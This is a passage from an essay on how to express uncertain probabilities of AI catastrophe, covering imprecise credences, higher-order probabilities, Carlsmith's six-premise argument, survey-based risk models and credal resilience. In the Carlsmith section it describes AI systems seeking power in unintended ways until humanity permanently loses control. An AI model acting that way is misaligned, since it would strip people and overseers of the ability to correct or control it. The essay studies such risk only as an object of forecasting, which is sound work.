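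The dispute has practical consequences for people who want to do good on a large scale. *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, endorsed Elga's conclusion in response to an argument, based on imprecise probabilities, that altruists have no impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. If the ranges are wide enough, almost every action is best under some probability in the set, so Levi's rule excludes very little.

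### When learning widens a range, or never narrows it

A person with imprecise probabilities can sometimes know in advance that new information will widen her range. This is called dilation, and the philosopher Roger White used an example of it to argue against imprecise probabilities. Suppose you know so little about a claim that your range for it is 10% to 90%. A friend who knows whether the claim is true paints over the markings on a fair coin. She writes the claim on one side and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side, and tosses the coin. Before you look, your credence in heads is exactly 50%.

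You then see that the coin has landed with the "true" version facing up. It has landed heads only if the claim is true, so your range for heads is now 10% to 90%. Your range would have been the same if the "false" version had landed facing up. White objects that if you know you will soon have this range whatever you see, you should apparently have it already. And what you saw hardly seems to be evidence about how a fair coin landed.

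A committee member who gives the claim a probability of 90% will raise her credence in heads to 90% if she sees the "true" version and lower it to 10% if she sees the "false" one. She thinks the two versions are equally likely, so her credence in heads still averages 50% across them. A member who gives the claim 10% does the reverse. Each updates as someone with a single credence should, and their new credences in heads differ only because they disagree about the claim. The committee's range is the same whichever version appears, but the members' positions within it are reversed.

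Despite this explanation, someone who follows the worst-case rule can still have reason to avoid free information. Suppose a ticket costs $40 and pays $100 on heads. If you decide before looking, every member of the committee expects a gain of $10. If you look first, the lowest expected value of the ticket falls to $10, and you will turn it down. You would therefore pay almost $10 not to look. Elga notes in his errata that the rule can require people to pay to avoid relevant information. I. J. Good proved that someone with a single probability function never has to do this, since she can always expect free information to leave her decision at least as good. A government that followed the worst-case rule could have a similar reason to refuse a free evaluation of an AI system.

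Very wide ranges have the opposite problem, called inertia. Someone who feels that she knows nothing about a risk might start with a range of 0% to 100%, then see evidence that is 100 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. A committee member who started at 1% is now at about 50%, but one who started at 0.01% is still at only about 1%, and others started lower still. However strong the evidence, every probability between 0% and 100% will still be held by some member, so her range never narrows and she can't learn anything about the risk.

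Walley accepted this result and thought complete ignorance was a poor place to start, so he recommended a set that comes close to it without reaching it. Suppose that, in the trials discussed earlier, the committee members' starting estimates of the success rate cover everything between 0% and 100%, but each member's starting opinion counts for only as much as two trials. After one success in ten trials, their estimates run from 8.3% to 25%. With more trials, the data increasingly outweigh every member's starting opinion and the range narrows. After 100 successes in 1,000 trials, it runs from 9.98% to 10.18%.

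There are no such trials for AI catastrophe, and someone has to decide how slowly the members of the set may change with new evidence and which extreme members to leave out. Those decisions largely determine the range, which is awkward for anyone who adopted a range to avoid going beyond the evidence.

### What the evidence can justify

James Joyce, who distinguished the specificity of evidence from its weight, has given one of the strongest defenses of imprecise probabilities. He calls them "the proper response to unspecific evidence" (quoted in Elga). In his view, even a reasoner with unlimited time and intelligence would have no basis for choosing 10% over 12% if she had only our evidence about AI. If she chose 10% anyway, she would be claiming to know something that the evidence does not show.

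In 2010 Joyce defended this view by developing the committee picture, which he credits to Elga. Each committee member holds one of the opinions that the evidence allows, and a person's state of belief is the whole committee. Dilation looks much less strange when one sees all the members rather than only the range. On this picture, the difficulty of finding a good decision rule also need not count against ranges as a description of belief. If the evidence leaves open whether a safeguard is worth its price, an accurate account of someone's beliefs should leave it open too.

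People who prefer single credences can reply that thin evidence already shows in how easily new evidence moves a credence, as with the untested coin. But that gives no reason to prefer betting on the tested coin for a single toss, as many people do. The two sides disagree about whether this preference is rational, and Ellsberg's urn experiment cannot settle the question because it shows only what people choose.

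Joyce's view also faces a problem about accuracy. He holds that credences are rational because of how close they come to the truth. Single credences have strictly proper scoring rules, under which a person expects the best score only if she reports what she really believes. No such rule exists for imprecise probabilities, and Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) used a proof of this in *Scoring Imprecise Credences* to argue that Joyce cannot keep both views.

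Joyce's argument also has a simpler problem. If the evidence cannot justify 10% over 12%, it probably cannot justify a lower limit of 5% over one of 4%. Some philosophers respond that the limits should be vague too. That may be accurate, but it doesn't help a government decide whether a price of 4.5 units is too high.

Sometimes, though, the limits follow from what a person already believes. Suppose an analyst thinks that an AI catastrophe will happen only if advanced systems develop dangerous goals and safety measures also fail. She gives the dangerous goals a probability of 30% and the failure of safety measures 75%, but she doesn't know how the two are connected. The probability that both happen cannot be higher than 30%, or lower than 5%, because the two probabilities add up to 105% and must overlap by at least 5 points. Assuming independence would give 22.5%, but she has no evidence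 for that assumption, so her two estimates support only the range from 5% to 30%.

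## Probabilities of probabilities

Attaching weights to the probabilities in a range produces a distribution over probabilities. Adviser B's distribution has only two values, 5% and 30%, with a weighted average of 10%. Other people might spread their weights smoothly from 0% to 100%. It is not obvious what the distribution adds beyond its average.

### Why a single decision needs only the average

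For one yes-or-no event and a decision that the government must make now, the rest adds nothing. Henry Kyburg, in *Higher Order Probabilities* (1987), gave the argument in a general form. Call the possible values of the right probability p₁, p₂ and so on, and their weights w₁, w₂ and so on. The person's overall probability must then be the weighted average:

P(catastrophe) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Someone who breaks this rule can be certain to lose money. Suppose B's distribution averages 10%, but he says his overall probability is 15%. He would pay 15 cents for a ticket that pays one euro if the event happens, based on the 15%, and sell the same ticket for 10 cents, based on his distribution. Anyone who made both trades with him would gain 5 cents whether or not the event happened.

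Expected losses work the same way. If B takes the weighted average of the losses at 5% and 30%, he gets 10 units, the same as from his 10%. An even split between 0% and 20% also gives 10 units. In this sense, probabilities of probabilities reduce to ordinary ones. Kyburg concluded that they "have nothing to contribute conceptually", because one ordinary distribution over both the candidate probabilities and the outcomes can replace them.

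### What the weights refer to

Another, older doubt was whether such weights mean anything. If a die may be loaded, the weights can describe beliefs about how it is loaded, which is a physical fact. The weights are harder to interpret for a one-off event, because its outcome cannot show what its probability was. If a probability is a state of mind, a person has only one credence in the event at a time, and it is unclear what she would be unsure about.

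Jimmie Savage admitted that people feel surer of some probabilities than of others, but he resisted adding a second layer of probabilities, partly because he worried about an infinite regress. If B needs a distribution because he is unsure of his 10%, he presumably needs another because he is unsure of the 80% and 20%, and so on. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* questions why anyone should be certain of the higher level when they are uncertain of the lower one, and notes that a small error at either level can change a decision. For example, if B should have given the 30% estimate a weight of 30% instead of 20%, his average would be 12.5% instead of 10%.

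The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to give the distribution an exact meaning. For any claim A, he defined a proposition A_p, which means roughly "the probability of A is p, whatever else you may have been told". A person's credences over the different values of p form her A_p distribution, and its average is her probability for A. Jaynes gave about 50% both to heads on a penny he had inspected and to the claim that there was once life on Mars. His distribution for the penny had a sharp peak at 50%, because a few more tosses would not change his mind, while his distribution for Mars was spread out, because one new fact could change his probability a lot. But A_p is a strange proposition, because no observation of Mars could show that it is true.

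De Finetti suggested in 1977 that the weights could refer to ordinary facts instead. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the idea in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (1987). On Pearl's account, you are unsure of a probability if you can think of other facts, which he calls contingencies, that are each reasonably likely and would change it substantially. Suppose a dishonest gambler made a coin in his basement. You think there is an 80% chance that it is fair, a 10% chance that it lands heads 60% of the time, and a 10% chance that it lands heads 40% of the time. These weights are all beliefs about what the gambler did. Your probability of heads is 50%, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points.

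Pearl also works through de Finetti's example of a football fan who doesn't want to give a single probability that his team will win. The team's chances depend on whether the league suspends the star player, whether the field is dry and whether the players will get a bonus. The fan has a probability for each of these, and a probability of winning for each combination, from 40% to 70%. The probabilities of winning average 53%, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points. He then learns that the star will play and hears a forecast that points to a wet field. The average rises to 55.6% and the standard deviation falls to 6.3 points. The same model produces both the average and the spread, so the fan doesn't need a separate theory of second-order probability. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) likewise treats higher-order probabilities as real but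 derived entirely from the original model.

The spread depends on which contingencies a person counts. Suppose a hidden bell will ring if and only if an ordinary coin lands heads. If the bell counts as a contingency, your probability of heads will go to either 0% or 100%, which is the widest possible spread. But mentioning the bell doesn't make anyone less sure that the coin has a 50% chance of heads. Pearl therefore excludes the consequences of an event and counts its direct causes, along with other possible causes of whatever has been observed. Even then, the spread depends on the model's level of detail, because a more detailed model includes more causes. With a complete physical description of the toss, the probability would again be 0% or 100%.

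Anyone with a 10% estimate of AI risk could also truthfully say "a 90% chance that the risk is 0% and a 10% chance that it is 100%", if the distribution ranges over whether the catastrophe happens. So anyone who gives a distribution needs to list the facts it ranges over, such as how hard AI systems turn out to be to control or how governments respond. Pearl also thought that confidence should not depend on whether the facts will come to light. A patient who refuses to answer a doctor's questions does not make the doctor's first estimate any firmer. By that standard, Adviser A could have a wide distribution even though she expects her estimate to stay at 10% for two years.

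### When the spread changes the answer

The collapse argument covers only one event. Suppose a developer releases ten AI systems, each with a 10% chance of causing a serious accident. If the developer knows that rate and the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Suppose instead that the ten systems share an unknown accident rate, and that B's distribution describes it. Each system still has a 10% chance of an accident, and the expected number of accidents is still one. But the chance of at least one is now:

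0.8 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) = 52%

| Accidents among ten systems | Known rate of 10% | Shared rate of 5% or 30% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 48% |
| At least one | 65% | 52% |
| Four or more | 1.3% | 7.1% |

The known rate is more dangerous if a single accident would be a catastrophe. If society can cope with three accidents but not four, the shared unknown rate is more than five times as dangerous. The two cases also call for different reactions to the first accident. The next system's risk stays at 10% if the rate is known, but if it is unknown, one accident raises the probability that the rate is 30% from 20% to 60%, which doubles the next system's risk to 20%.

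The spread also matters when an estimate combines several premises. Suppose an analyst thinks a catastrophe requires two premises to be true and gives each a probability of 50%. If they are independent, the probability of both is 25%. But her doubt about each may come from the same source, such as whether advanced AI will be hard to control. Suppose each premise has a probability of 90% if it is hard to control and 10% if it isn't. The probability of both is then 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 41%. If either premise alone would be enough for a catastrophe, the shared doubt instead lowers the probability, from 75% under independence to 59%.

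### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He divided the argument for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan strategically and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power.
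2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the deployed systems will seek power in ways that have a very large impact, such as over $1 trillion in damage.
5. This will grow until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
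6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, and reached an overall estimate of about 5%. Multiplying these probabilities is correct even if the premises are connected. In the example of two premises, the analyst should notice that if the first is true, AI is probably hard to control. Her probability for the second should then be 82%, and 50% × 82% is 41%. It is hard to remember to do this at every step, and to imagine what the world would be like if several uncertain claims were true.

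Carlsmith called the estimate "highly-unstable", and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Small changes in six probabilities can move their product that far. If all six were 60%, the product would be 4.7%, and at 68% it would be 9.9%. Few people could confidently choose between 60% and 68% for a claim about AI in 2070. "Highly-unstable" is a fair warning, but it doesn't specify how far the estimate might move or which premise would move it.

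### Froolow's "Dissolving AI Risk"

Alex Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022) replaces single probabilities with distributions. He posted the essay under the name Froolow for a contest in which the Future Fund, a grantmaker, offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk. He surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in the subject, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginal experts. They gave probabilities for six steps adapted from Carlsmith's, assuming that someone invents human-level AI. Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers and repeat this 5,000 times.

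| Summary of the answers | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Product of the average answers to each step | 18.7% |
| Ordinary mean of the 5,000 results | 9.65% |
| Median of the 5,000 results | About 3% |
| Geometric mean of the odds of the 5,000 results | 1.6% |

The last method converts each probability to odds, takes the geometric mean of the odds and converts that mean back to a probability. This gives very small probabilities much more influence than an ordinary mean does. Bates used the 1.6% as his headline figure, but put more emphasis on the finding that about half of the results were below 3%. About 5% were at 50% or above, and these pull the mean far above the median. One low answer makes the whole product small, and a high answer at another step cannot make up for it, because no probability can exceed 100%.

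In the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, an employee of the foundation behind the contest objected that the ordinary mean should guide action. Suppose your chance of winning a bet is either 1% or 49%, with equal probability, and you gain $80 if you win and lose $20 otherwise. Your overall chance of winning is 25%, so your expected gain is $5. The geometric mean of the odds gives a chance of about 9%, which would lead you to wrongly refuse the bet. This is the collapse argument again, and it seems right. If a catastrophe would cost 100 units, a government that believed Bates's distribution should pay 5 units for complete protection, even though the risk is below 3% in about half of the simulated cases.

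The simulation also did not lower the mean. Another commenter asked Bates to take the ordinary average of the answers to each step and multiply the six averages. This gave 9.74%, almost the same as the mean of the 5,000 results, because the mean of a product equals the product of the means if the draws are independent. The 18.7% was higher because Bates had calculated each step's average from the odds.

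Sampling each step independently is a more serious problem. One commenter imagined two people, Aida, who gives 10% for each of the six steps, and Bjorn, who gives 99%. Aida's overall estimate is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%, so the average is 47%. Picking each step's answer at random from one or the other gives an average of only 2.6%, because most of the results include some of Aida's low probabilities. The survey showed a smaller effect of the same kind. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers, the mean was about 17.3%, so mixing the answers may have removed almost half of the estimated risk, though missing answers probably explain part of the gap.

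It is also unclear whose uncertainty the distribution describes. The survey asked for point estimates, so all the spread comes from disagreement between respondents. Someone who is sure that survival depends on a fair coin toss would answer 50%, and so would someone who thinks AI is equally likely to be very easy or very hard to control. Bates's method treats them the same. It is also sensitive to a few extreme answers, and when he reran the model without them, the 1.6% rose to about 7%.

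The result also depends on the form of the model. If someone sets the probability of each of six steps at random between 10% and 90%, with an average of 50%, a catastrophe that requires all six has a mean probability of 1.6%. If survival requires all six instead, the mean probability of catastrophe is 98.4%. Bates found no published numerical model of the second kind and said that he had not tested this choice properly.

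Bates had a better reason for looking at the whole distribution. He compared AI risk to a house with a 10% annual risk of fire. Suppose you learn that an electrician did dangerous work in the neighborhood. If he wired your house, the risk is 50%, and if he didn't, it is 1%. You would want to find out who did the wiring before deciding whether to replace it. The 10% is still right if you can't find out, but it would be a poor guide to what to investigate.

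This works because the electrician is a definite fact about the house. A commenter showed how misleading a distribution can be without such a fact. A 10% risk could be an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, or it could be a 10% chance of 99.1% and a 90% chance of 0.1%. In the second case, a safety policy could be extremely valuable if it can influence which of the two risks we face, even though the outcome is nearly settled under either one. Bates's survey does not show which kind of uncertainty his respondents had in mind.

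### Models that carry expert ranges through a calculation

More recent models apply the same technique to narrower questions. In a project led by the research organization SaferAI, Murray, Quarks and colleagues estimated the annual economic damage from nine kinds of cyberattack (*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, 2025). They multiplied four factors: the number of attackers, the attacks each attempts per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage if it does. The project follows the general approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given benchmark task. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) explains that such models must rely heavily on experts at first because there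 are few historical precedents.

For one kind of attack, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates with confidence intervals, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. The researchers fitted a distribution to each interval. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation for each expert, repeatedly drawing random values and calculating the result, and combined the experts' results. This avoids the problem with Aida and Bjorn, because it never mixes one expert's view of the attackers with another's view of the damage. An expert's own errors can still be connected, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a companion paper, lists copulas, a statistical tool for modeling such dependence.

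The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, and they varied more as the benchmark tasks became harder. Murray and colleagues also had language models act as experts. The models gave narrower ranges than the humans, especially for more capable AI, and predicted less total risk. A narrow range from a language model may therefore be weak evidence of how much anyone knows. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures yet, but hope that publishing numbers will help experts find exactly where they disagree. Cyberattacks happen often enough for later data to correct some of these estimates, an advantage Bates's model lacks.

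In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculated how much a society should pay to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They then varied their assumptions to see whether the conclusion changed, without assigning a probability distribution to them. Even low probabilities of catastrophe justified large investments in safety. With this method, there is no need to decide how likely each value is if the conclusion holds for every plausible one.

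### When the argument itself may be wrong

All these models assume that their own structure is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, gave a formula that allows for a mistake. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report concludes that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe. You think there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. Multiplying these two chances gives one in a million, so your estimate should be about a thousand times higher than the report's, almost entirely because of the possible flaw.

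A one-in-a-thousand chance that an argument is flawed may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospitals get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though such mistakes can kill. Ord and colleagues suggest asking separately whether the theory is adequate, whether the model built from it is adequate and whether the calculations are correct. If someone put these at 90%, 80% and 99% for an argument about AI, the argument would have about a 71% chance of being sound.

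The correction can matter even for moderate estimates of AI risk, because arguments about AI risk are much less secure than calculations in physics. Ord and colleagues thought it hardly matters for moderate risks, where it might change 10% to 10.001%, which is true if flaws are rare. But suppose an argument gives a risk of 10% and has a 30% chance of being flawed. If the risk would be 25% without the argument, the overall estimate is 14.5%, and if it would be 2%, the estimate is 7.6%. Low estimates are especially sensitive to the correction. Someone who accepted Bates's 1.6%, but saw a 20% chance that his model was wrong and a 15% risk in that case, should estimate 4.3%.

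These corrections are guesses too, and Ord and colleagues accept that no argument can fully account for its own possible flaws. They recommend finding a second, independent argument. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 1%. The gain is smaller for arguments about AI that share an assumption. If there is a 5% chance that the assumption is false and ruins both arguments, the chance that both are flawed is at least 5%.

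## Resilience as expected change in an estimate

A person can say how far her estimate would move if she learned more, instead of describing a whole distribution over probabilities. An estimate that would hardly move is resilient. In *Resiliency, propensities, and causal necessity* (1977), Brian Skyrms applied the idea to chances in science, because he thought a well-confirmed theory should give chances that stay nearly the same when experimental conditions vary. He later extended it to degrees of belief.

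Dziurosz-Serafinowicz, in *Divergent Level-Relative Chances and the General Principle*, sets out Skyrms's measure. You list the facts you might learn, work out what the probability would become after each one, and find the largest change. Resilience is one minus that change:

resilience of P(A) = 1 − the largest |P(A | F) − P(A)| for any fact F on the list

Suppose the list contains only the result of one more toss. Either result would move the credence for the untested coin by about 17 percentage points, so its resilience is 0.83. The coin already tossed 10,000 times has a resilience of 0.99995. If the list instead contains whatever the two advisers might learn in the next two years, Adviser A's resilience is 1. Adviser B's is 0.8, because his estimate could change by at most 20 percentage points, from 10% to 30%.

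This measure ignores how likely the largest change is. Suppose a third adviser also says 10%, but thinks she has a 1% chance of moving to 30% and a 99% chance of moving to 9.8%. Her resilience is also 0.8, although she expects to move by only 0.4 percentage points on average, while B expects to move by 8. Most people who use the word "resilience" now mean the average change. The EA Forum entry *Credal resilience* calls a credence more resilient the less someone expects it to change. A commenter there pointed out that the entry's only example is a coin, while people most need the idea for one-off events.

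Resilience also depends on what is on the list. If the list included the catastrophe itself, both advisers would score 0.1, because learning that a catastrophe had occurred would raise either adviser's estimate from 10% to 100%.

### Keeping the number and adding the movement

Gregory Lewis, in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, turned the idea into practical advice. He imagines making a quick guess that there is a 12% chance that the UN will declare a famine in South Sudan this year. Many people would say "10%" or "pretty unlikely" instead, to avoid sounding too sure. Lewis would keep the 12% and add that he would expect his estimate to change by 6 percentage points if he spent another five hours on the question.

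He could also compare himself with a better forecaster. For example, he might say 12%, with a 95% interval of 0% to 45% for the median answer of superforecasters (generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-term questions). Lewis recommends such comparisons when nobody will ever learn the true value. We can measure someone's height, so an ordinary interval around a guess is enough. But we will never find out what probability people should have given a Trump win before the 2016 election, and the same is true of AI risk.

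Someone who has never heard of a town might give a 50% probability that it is before noon there. She would give the same probability to a fair coin landing heads, but she expects a few seconds of searching online to move her estimate for the town close to 0% or 100%. Saying "about 50%" would convey this poorly, because it suggests that she expects her estimate to end up near 50%.

A forecaster can also check this kind of statement. After five more hours of work, Lewis can see how far his estimate moved, and over many questions he can learn how well he predicts his own revisions.

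For Adviser B, the average size of the change over two years is:

0.2 × 20 points + 0.8 × 5 points = 8 points

The standard deviation is 10 points, because squaring the changes gives the larger one more weight. B could therefore say that he expects to move by 8 points or by 10, depending on which measure he uses. Neither figure shows that his estimate will probably fall a little and might rise a lot. If he has only two outcomes in mind, he would do better to give both with their probabilities.

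### What rounding costs

Lewis objects to rounding because it throws information away. A whole-number percentage carries about 6.6 bits and a multiple of ten about 3.3, so rounding to the nearest ten loses about half the information. Commenters on his essay replied that the half you keep is much more useful, and he agreed. It usually matters more whether a risk is in the teens or the forties than whether it is 12% or 13%.

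But rounding errors can build up. If someone estimates the benefit of preventing a famine and rounds the risk from 12% to 10%, every later figure will be a sixth too low. The error can be larger in an argument with several steps. Six premises at 66% each multiply to 8.3%, but rounding each to 70% raises the product to 11.8%.

Forecasting tournaments provide some evidence on how much rounding reduces accuracy. They often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Lewis reports from two papers that sorting forecasts into seven bins significantly worsened everyone's scores, even those of mediocre forecasters. Rounding to the nearest ten percentage points significantly worsened superforecasters' scores but not others'. Rounding to the nearest five did not significantly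 worsen even the superforecasters' scores.

Lewis thinks that rounding makes most people's forecasts worse too, but by too little for the tests to detect, so the last digit may not be just noise. The arithmetic makes this plausible. If the right probability is 12% and someone says 10%, her expected Brier score gets worse by 0.02², or 0.0004, from about 0.106. Detecting that difference at the usual level of significance would take about 4,000 independent questions of this kind. Lewis also notes that rounding does more harm when it is coarser and when the forecaster is better, as one would expect if the loss were always there. Superforecasters also often give values between multiples of five, which would make their forecasts worse if only the multiples of five were informative.

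The tournaments can't show whether the last digit of a 12% estimate of AI catastrophe adds accuracy, because nobody has a track record on such questions. Still, the Brier score can understate how much rounding matters when the stakes are high. Rounding a 3% risk to zero worsens the expected score by only 0.0009 if 3% is right. But if the catastrophe would cost 100 units, rounding would lower the most the government would pay for full protection from 3 units to zero.

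Suppose the protection costs 11 units, so that it is worth buying if the risk is 12% but not if it is 10%. Someone might also reply that a decision this sensitive to the estimate is too fragile to take seriously. Lewis would take the sensitivity as a sign that the guess is worth improving. If there is no time for that, or if more work doesn't help, he would still act on 12%, since that is slightly better in expectation.

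A commenter argued that if you tell a man in a pub there is a 12.4% chance of famine in Sudan, he will probably take you for an expert, because people don't normally give such an exact figure without good grounds. He may then trust you more than someone who knows the country but says 10%. Another commenter doubted that adding how far you expect the estimate to move would fully correct this impression, and thought that "I'd expect to move by 6%" could also sound overconfident.

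Lewis answered that listeners will probably anchor on whatever number they hear, so it might as well be the best one. He suggested saying "roughly 12%", and cared less about giving the expected movement precisely. But he accepted that "roughly 10%" may be better for a listener who would misunderstand anything more exact. He also saw no point in doing this for trivial matters, such as telling a friend when you will be back from the shops. His advice seems most useful for a number that someone else will use in a calculation, and less useful for a newspaper interview.

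### Why expected rises and falls must balance

Adviser B's possible future estimates average 10%, his estimate today, and this follows from the rules of probability. Let C be the catastrophe, and let E₁, E₂ and so on be the different bodies of evidence he might have in two years, exactly one of which he will get. Then:

P(C) = P(E₁) × P(C | E₁) + P(E₂) × P(C | E₂) + …

If B updates by Bayes' rule, P(C | E₁) is the estimate he will hold after learning E₁. The left-hand side is his current estimate, and the right-hand side is therefore the average of his possible future estimates, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is. He can expect his estimate to change a lot, but the expected rises and falls must cancel out.

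The expected change can be zero even when a rise is much more likely than a fall, although people sometimes assume the two must be equally likely. Joseph Carlsmith gives an example in an essay on predictable changes of mind about AI risk. You are 99% sure that Trump won an election, and you are about to open the newspaper. You should be 99% sure that your credence will rise. But it can rise by only one percentage point, and there is a 1% chance that it will fall by 99.

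The rule also helps interpret looser statements. Suppose someone at 10% says that with another hour of thought she would go "up or down by a factor of two", to 20% or 5%. For these to average 10%, she must give the move to 20% a probability of one third. If she thought the two equally likely, they would average 12.5%.

The rule also limits how likely a large rise can be. If your credence is 10%, the chance that it will ever reach 50% can't be more than one in five, and it can equal one in five only if you are certain to end up at zero otherwise. In general, you can't think there is more than a 1/x chance that your credence will grow to x times its present size. Adviser B's 20% chance of tripling his estimate is within the limit of one third.

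All this assumes that you trust your future judgment. Carlsmith mentions people with a fear of flying, who know they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane. They shouldn't raise their estimate now, because they expect the later one to be less accurate. The derivation also covers only new evidence. Real people, unlike perfect reasoners, also change their minds just by thinking longer. If someone trusts her own reflection and expects it to raise her estimate on average, she has the same reason to raise it today.

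### Carlsmith on becoming more worried

Carlsmith wrote his essay after the release of GPT-4, when many people who had dismissed AI risk became worried about it. He thought this could make sense for people who had not expected AI to improve so much so soon. But someone who thinks the risk is low should not normally be able to predict that the next model will make her much more worried, though Carlsmith had noticed this pattern in himself.

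He gives an example with GPT-6, which did not exist at the time. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". If it is, you would put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Your estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But you may find it hard to imagine such a system vividly, and might guess that you would put the risk at only 20% if it were scary smart. Your estimate today would then be 18%, and your estimate if GPT-6 did turn out scary smart would jump to 50% when you saw it.

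This makes you inconsistent in a way that could cost you money. Suppose you agree to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens. The sale will go ahead only if GPT-6 is scary smart, and you expect the ticket to be worth $20 to you at that point. If GPT-6 does turn out to be scary smart, you will think the ticket is worth $50 and have to sell it for $30.

Carlsmith found a similar mistake in his own estimate of 5%. He had given a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by 2070, so the 5% implied a risk of about 8% if it did. When he imagined facing such systems, he did not expect to be 92% sure that things would be fine. By his own rule, he should have thought it less than 50% likely that his estimate would ever double, but it doubled soon afterwards. He considered whether new evidence might explain the change, but also allowed that he had simply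 been wrong.

Rising worry can be reasonable, though. In an example he credits to the researcher Katja Grace, you are in a boat on a river, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. Any waterfall there has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign one mile ahead that says so. You therefore have an 80% chance of passing that point without seeing a sign, and your estimate will then rise to 10%, even though you will probably survive.

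Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely and carries a small risk is in much the same position. She should expect to become somewhat more worried as the technology arrives, but that alone can only raise her estimate from 8% to 10%. If her estimate rises to 50%, either she has learned something else or her first estimate was wrong.

The limits are very strict for people with extreme estimates. Carlsmith cites the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million. Someone with that credence can assign at most a 0.01% chance to ever seeing evidence that raises it to 0.2%. Similarly, someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe can assign at most a 1% chance to their estimate ever falling to 99%.

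Carlsmith warns against using these limits to keep a new estimate low. If someone now finds that the evidence supports 20%, she should say 20%, even if her earlier estimate implied that she would almost certainly never go that high. She may just have made the earlier estimate carelessly.

Expecting repeated swings is harder to justify than expecting a single jump. A commenter on the essay considered someone who expects to go from 20% to 30% and back ten times. The probability of rising from 20% to 30% is at most 2/3. The probability of falling back, which raises her credence in survival from 70% to 80%, is at most 7/8. The chance of ten full swings is therefore at most (2/3 × 7/8)¹⁰, or about 0.5%.

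Yet Carlsmith says that his own worry goes up and down like this. On some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others the argument for catastrophe seems oddly specific. Grace suggested to him that people may be able to keep only part of the evidence in mind at once. If so, the swings come from attention, not learning, and someone who has them should probably report an average over several weeks, because otherwise their expected update will mostly reflect their moods.

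### How much movement to expect in total

How much people should expect to change their minds is also exactly related to how much they should expect to learn. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) uses this relation to test whether people update rationally. It measures uncertainty about a yes-or-no question as p(1 − p), where p is the person's credence. This is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 10%, and zero at 0% or 100%. It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in credence. For anyone who updates by Bayes' rule, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in p(1 − p).

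The proof takes one line of algebra. If a credence moves from p to q, then:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The left-hand side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. On the right, 2p − 1 is known today, and p − q averages zero because expected rises and falls cancel. So each side averages zero at every step.

Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and wants to know whether both will land heads. Her estimate starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, her estimate drops to 0% and stays there, for a total movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, her estimate rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

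For Adviser B, the expected movement over two years is:

0.2 × 0.20² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.01

This is also the variance of his future estimate, and its square root is the standard deviation of 10 points. His uncertainty today is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. In two years he expects it to be 0.2 × 0.21 + 0.8 × 0.0475 = 0.08, which is 0.01 lower, as the identity implies. He therefore expects his uncertainty about the catastrophe to fall by one ninth over the next two years.

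Adviser A expects to remove none of hers in that time. But if the question has a deadline, such as the end of the century, both advisers' estimates will be 0% or 100% once it is settled. The table is based on the assumption that neither learns anything between the end of the two years and the outcome.

| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected squared movement in the first two years | 0 | 0.01 |
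| Expected squared movement after that | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Total squared movement | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Total of the average changes, without squaring | 18 points | 24 points |

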